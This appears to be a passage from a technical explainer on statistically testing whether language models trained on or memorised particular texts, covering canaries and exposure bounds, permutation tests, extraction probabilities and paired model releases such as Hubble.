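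Testing other unseen texts doesn't show how often a model trained without a particular text would still give it a low loss. Suppose half of all training runs without the text would produce a model that gives it a low loss, while every other unseen text always gets a high loss. A test that looks for low loss would have a false positive rate of 50% for that text, but the rate estimated from the other texts would be zero. The non-training baseline used in completion tests has the same limitation, because its false positive rate is an average over similar passages.

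Another proposal is to compare the published text with the author's unpublished drafts, but the drafts may be less polished, and publishing a text also affects other documents. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. Even a model that never trained on the books would assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because many web pages discuss the version she published.

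A random choice made before training avoids both problems. The publisher draws one string from $N$ equally likely candidates, publishes only that one, and later ranks all $N$ by the model's loss. In any model, at most $k$ candidates can rank in the top $k$. If the model didn't train on the chosen string, and the choice affected nothing else in its data, then

$$\Pr(\mathrm{rank} \le k) \le \frac{k}{N}$$

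This bound equals $2^{-\mathrm{exposure}}$ for a canary of rank $k$. An exposure of 10 bits therefore corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, and 20 bits to about 1 in a million.

A news site could hide a random code, or canary, in each page, where few people would read or quote it. Publishers can also watermark their text by using a random key to favour certain words, and a later test can detect the watermark in the model's output. But a developer's cleaning process might remove hidden codes, and the model may learn too little from a single occurrence for the canary to rank highly. A successful test shows only that the developer trained on the canary, not that the model memorised the article around it.

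### Exact tests for whole models

Randomness can also come from the way a developer splits a collection into training and held-out data. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) use such splits to test image generators for copying. They calculate how much more closely a generator's output resembles the training images than the held-out ones. Then they shuffle the "training" and "held-out" labels 199 times and recalculate the difference each time. If no shuffle gives a difference as large as the real one, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. The test is exact for any measure of resemblance and any number of images if the split was random.

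Even an exact test can lead to the wrong conclusion about memorisation. Majhi and Bagchi tested 24 image generators that copied almost nothing and 4 that copied at least a fifth of their output. A test based on the share of generated images whose nearest match was a training image flagged all 4 copiers, but also 7 of the other 24. The output of those 7 was disproportionately close to training images, so the test was right to reject the hypothesis that it made no difference whether an image had been used in training, but they still copied almost nothing. Counting only near-duplicates flagged the 4 copiers and none of the other 24.

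With language models, an exact test could likewise detect membership rather than memorisation, so a test for memorisation should count recited passages.

Claims about single images are harder to test because there are no labels to shuffle. Majhi and Bagchi first ranked each source image against random images by similarity to the image Stable Diffusion generated from the source's caption. This wrongly flagged 596 of 2,365 control images, because a caption describes its own image, so the output resembles that image even without memorisation. They fixed this by comparing each control's output with that control's own source. In a completion test, the prefix similarly gives clues to the suffix, so the test must compare the model's continuation of a control passage with that passage's own ending.

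### Long extractions and paired releases

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept one kind of evidence that needs no planning: a long, unpredictable stretch of the text in the model's output. If the tester tries $P$ prompts and there are $U$ plausible continuations, about equally likely, the chance that a model would produce the right one without training on it is at most about $P/U$. Suppose a 50-token suffix has two equally plausible choices at each of 30 positions. That gives $2^{30}$, or about a billion, continuations, so the chance after 1,000 prompts is about one in a million.

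The calculation is rough because nobody can count the plausible continuations of real text, and they are never equally likely. A counting sequence has essentially one plausible continuation, while a paragraph from a newspaper investigation has so many that the exact number hardly matters.

Extraction still doesn't identify the source document, as the removal-and-retraining study showed. Membership tests also have trouble separating similar sources. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that these tests often misclassify close neighbours of a training example as training examples.

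Developers could make the causal question much easier to answer by releasing models in pairs. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, with models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Each standard model has a partner trained on almost the same data plus inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each of these texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Anyone can compare the two models in a pair, or compare texts that appeared often in one model's data with similar texts that never appeared.

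*Hubble* trained its core models from scratch and used a different design from Huang and colleagues' experiments, so it is not a direct replication. It supports their emphasis on frequency, but adds that frequency matters relative to corpus size, since the same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger corpus. In a separate set of models, text inserted only during part of training could be forgotten later.

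These models could also supply the paired copies for the trajectory-curvature experiment suggested earlier, and for similar tests of loss curvature or a probe. The results might not hold for much larger models, since Llama 3 was trained on 30 times as many tokens as the largest *Hubble* models.

### Cost and cheaper substitutes

Counterfactual memorisation needs the most computation of these tests. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 models per collection, although separate groups of 96 gave nearly the same ranking of documents. Huang and colleagues' design needs only two training runs. On one high-end graphics processor, a run over a million examples took about 3 hours for the 160M model and 16 hours for the 2.8B model. However, the design tests only newly inserted text and can't remove a passage that the model learned before the copies split.

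If the developer has published checkpoints and the order of the training data, a researcher can test a real passage without training another model. As with the medical abbreviations, the researcher runs the passage through the last checkpoint saved before the model reached it. If that checkpoint can't complete the passage but a later one can, the model may have memorised it, or may only have improved at predicting that kind of text. Running similar unseen passages through both checkpoints shows how much of the change is general improvement.

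For most commercial systems, the tester has one finished model and can't train another. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes this as the most realistic setting for an audit. The best substitute for a model that never saw the text is usually a completion test with a baseline from unseen text. This is enough for a long, distinctive passage, but not for short strings, templates or claims that one particular document was the source.

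Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that a membership test doesn't need a precisely known false positive rate if it is only used to choose which passages to check.
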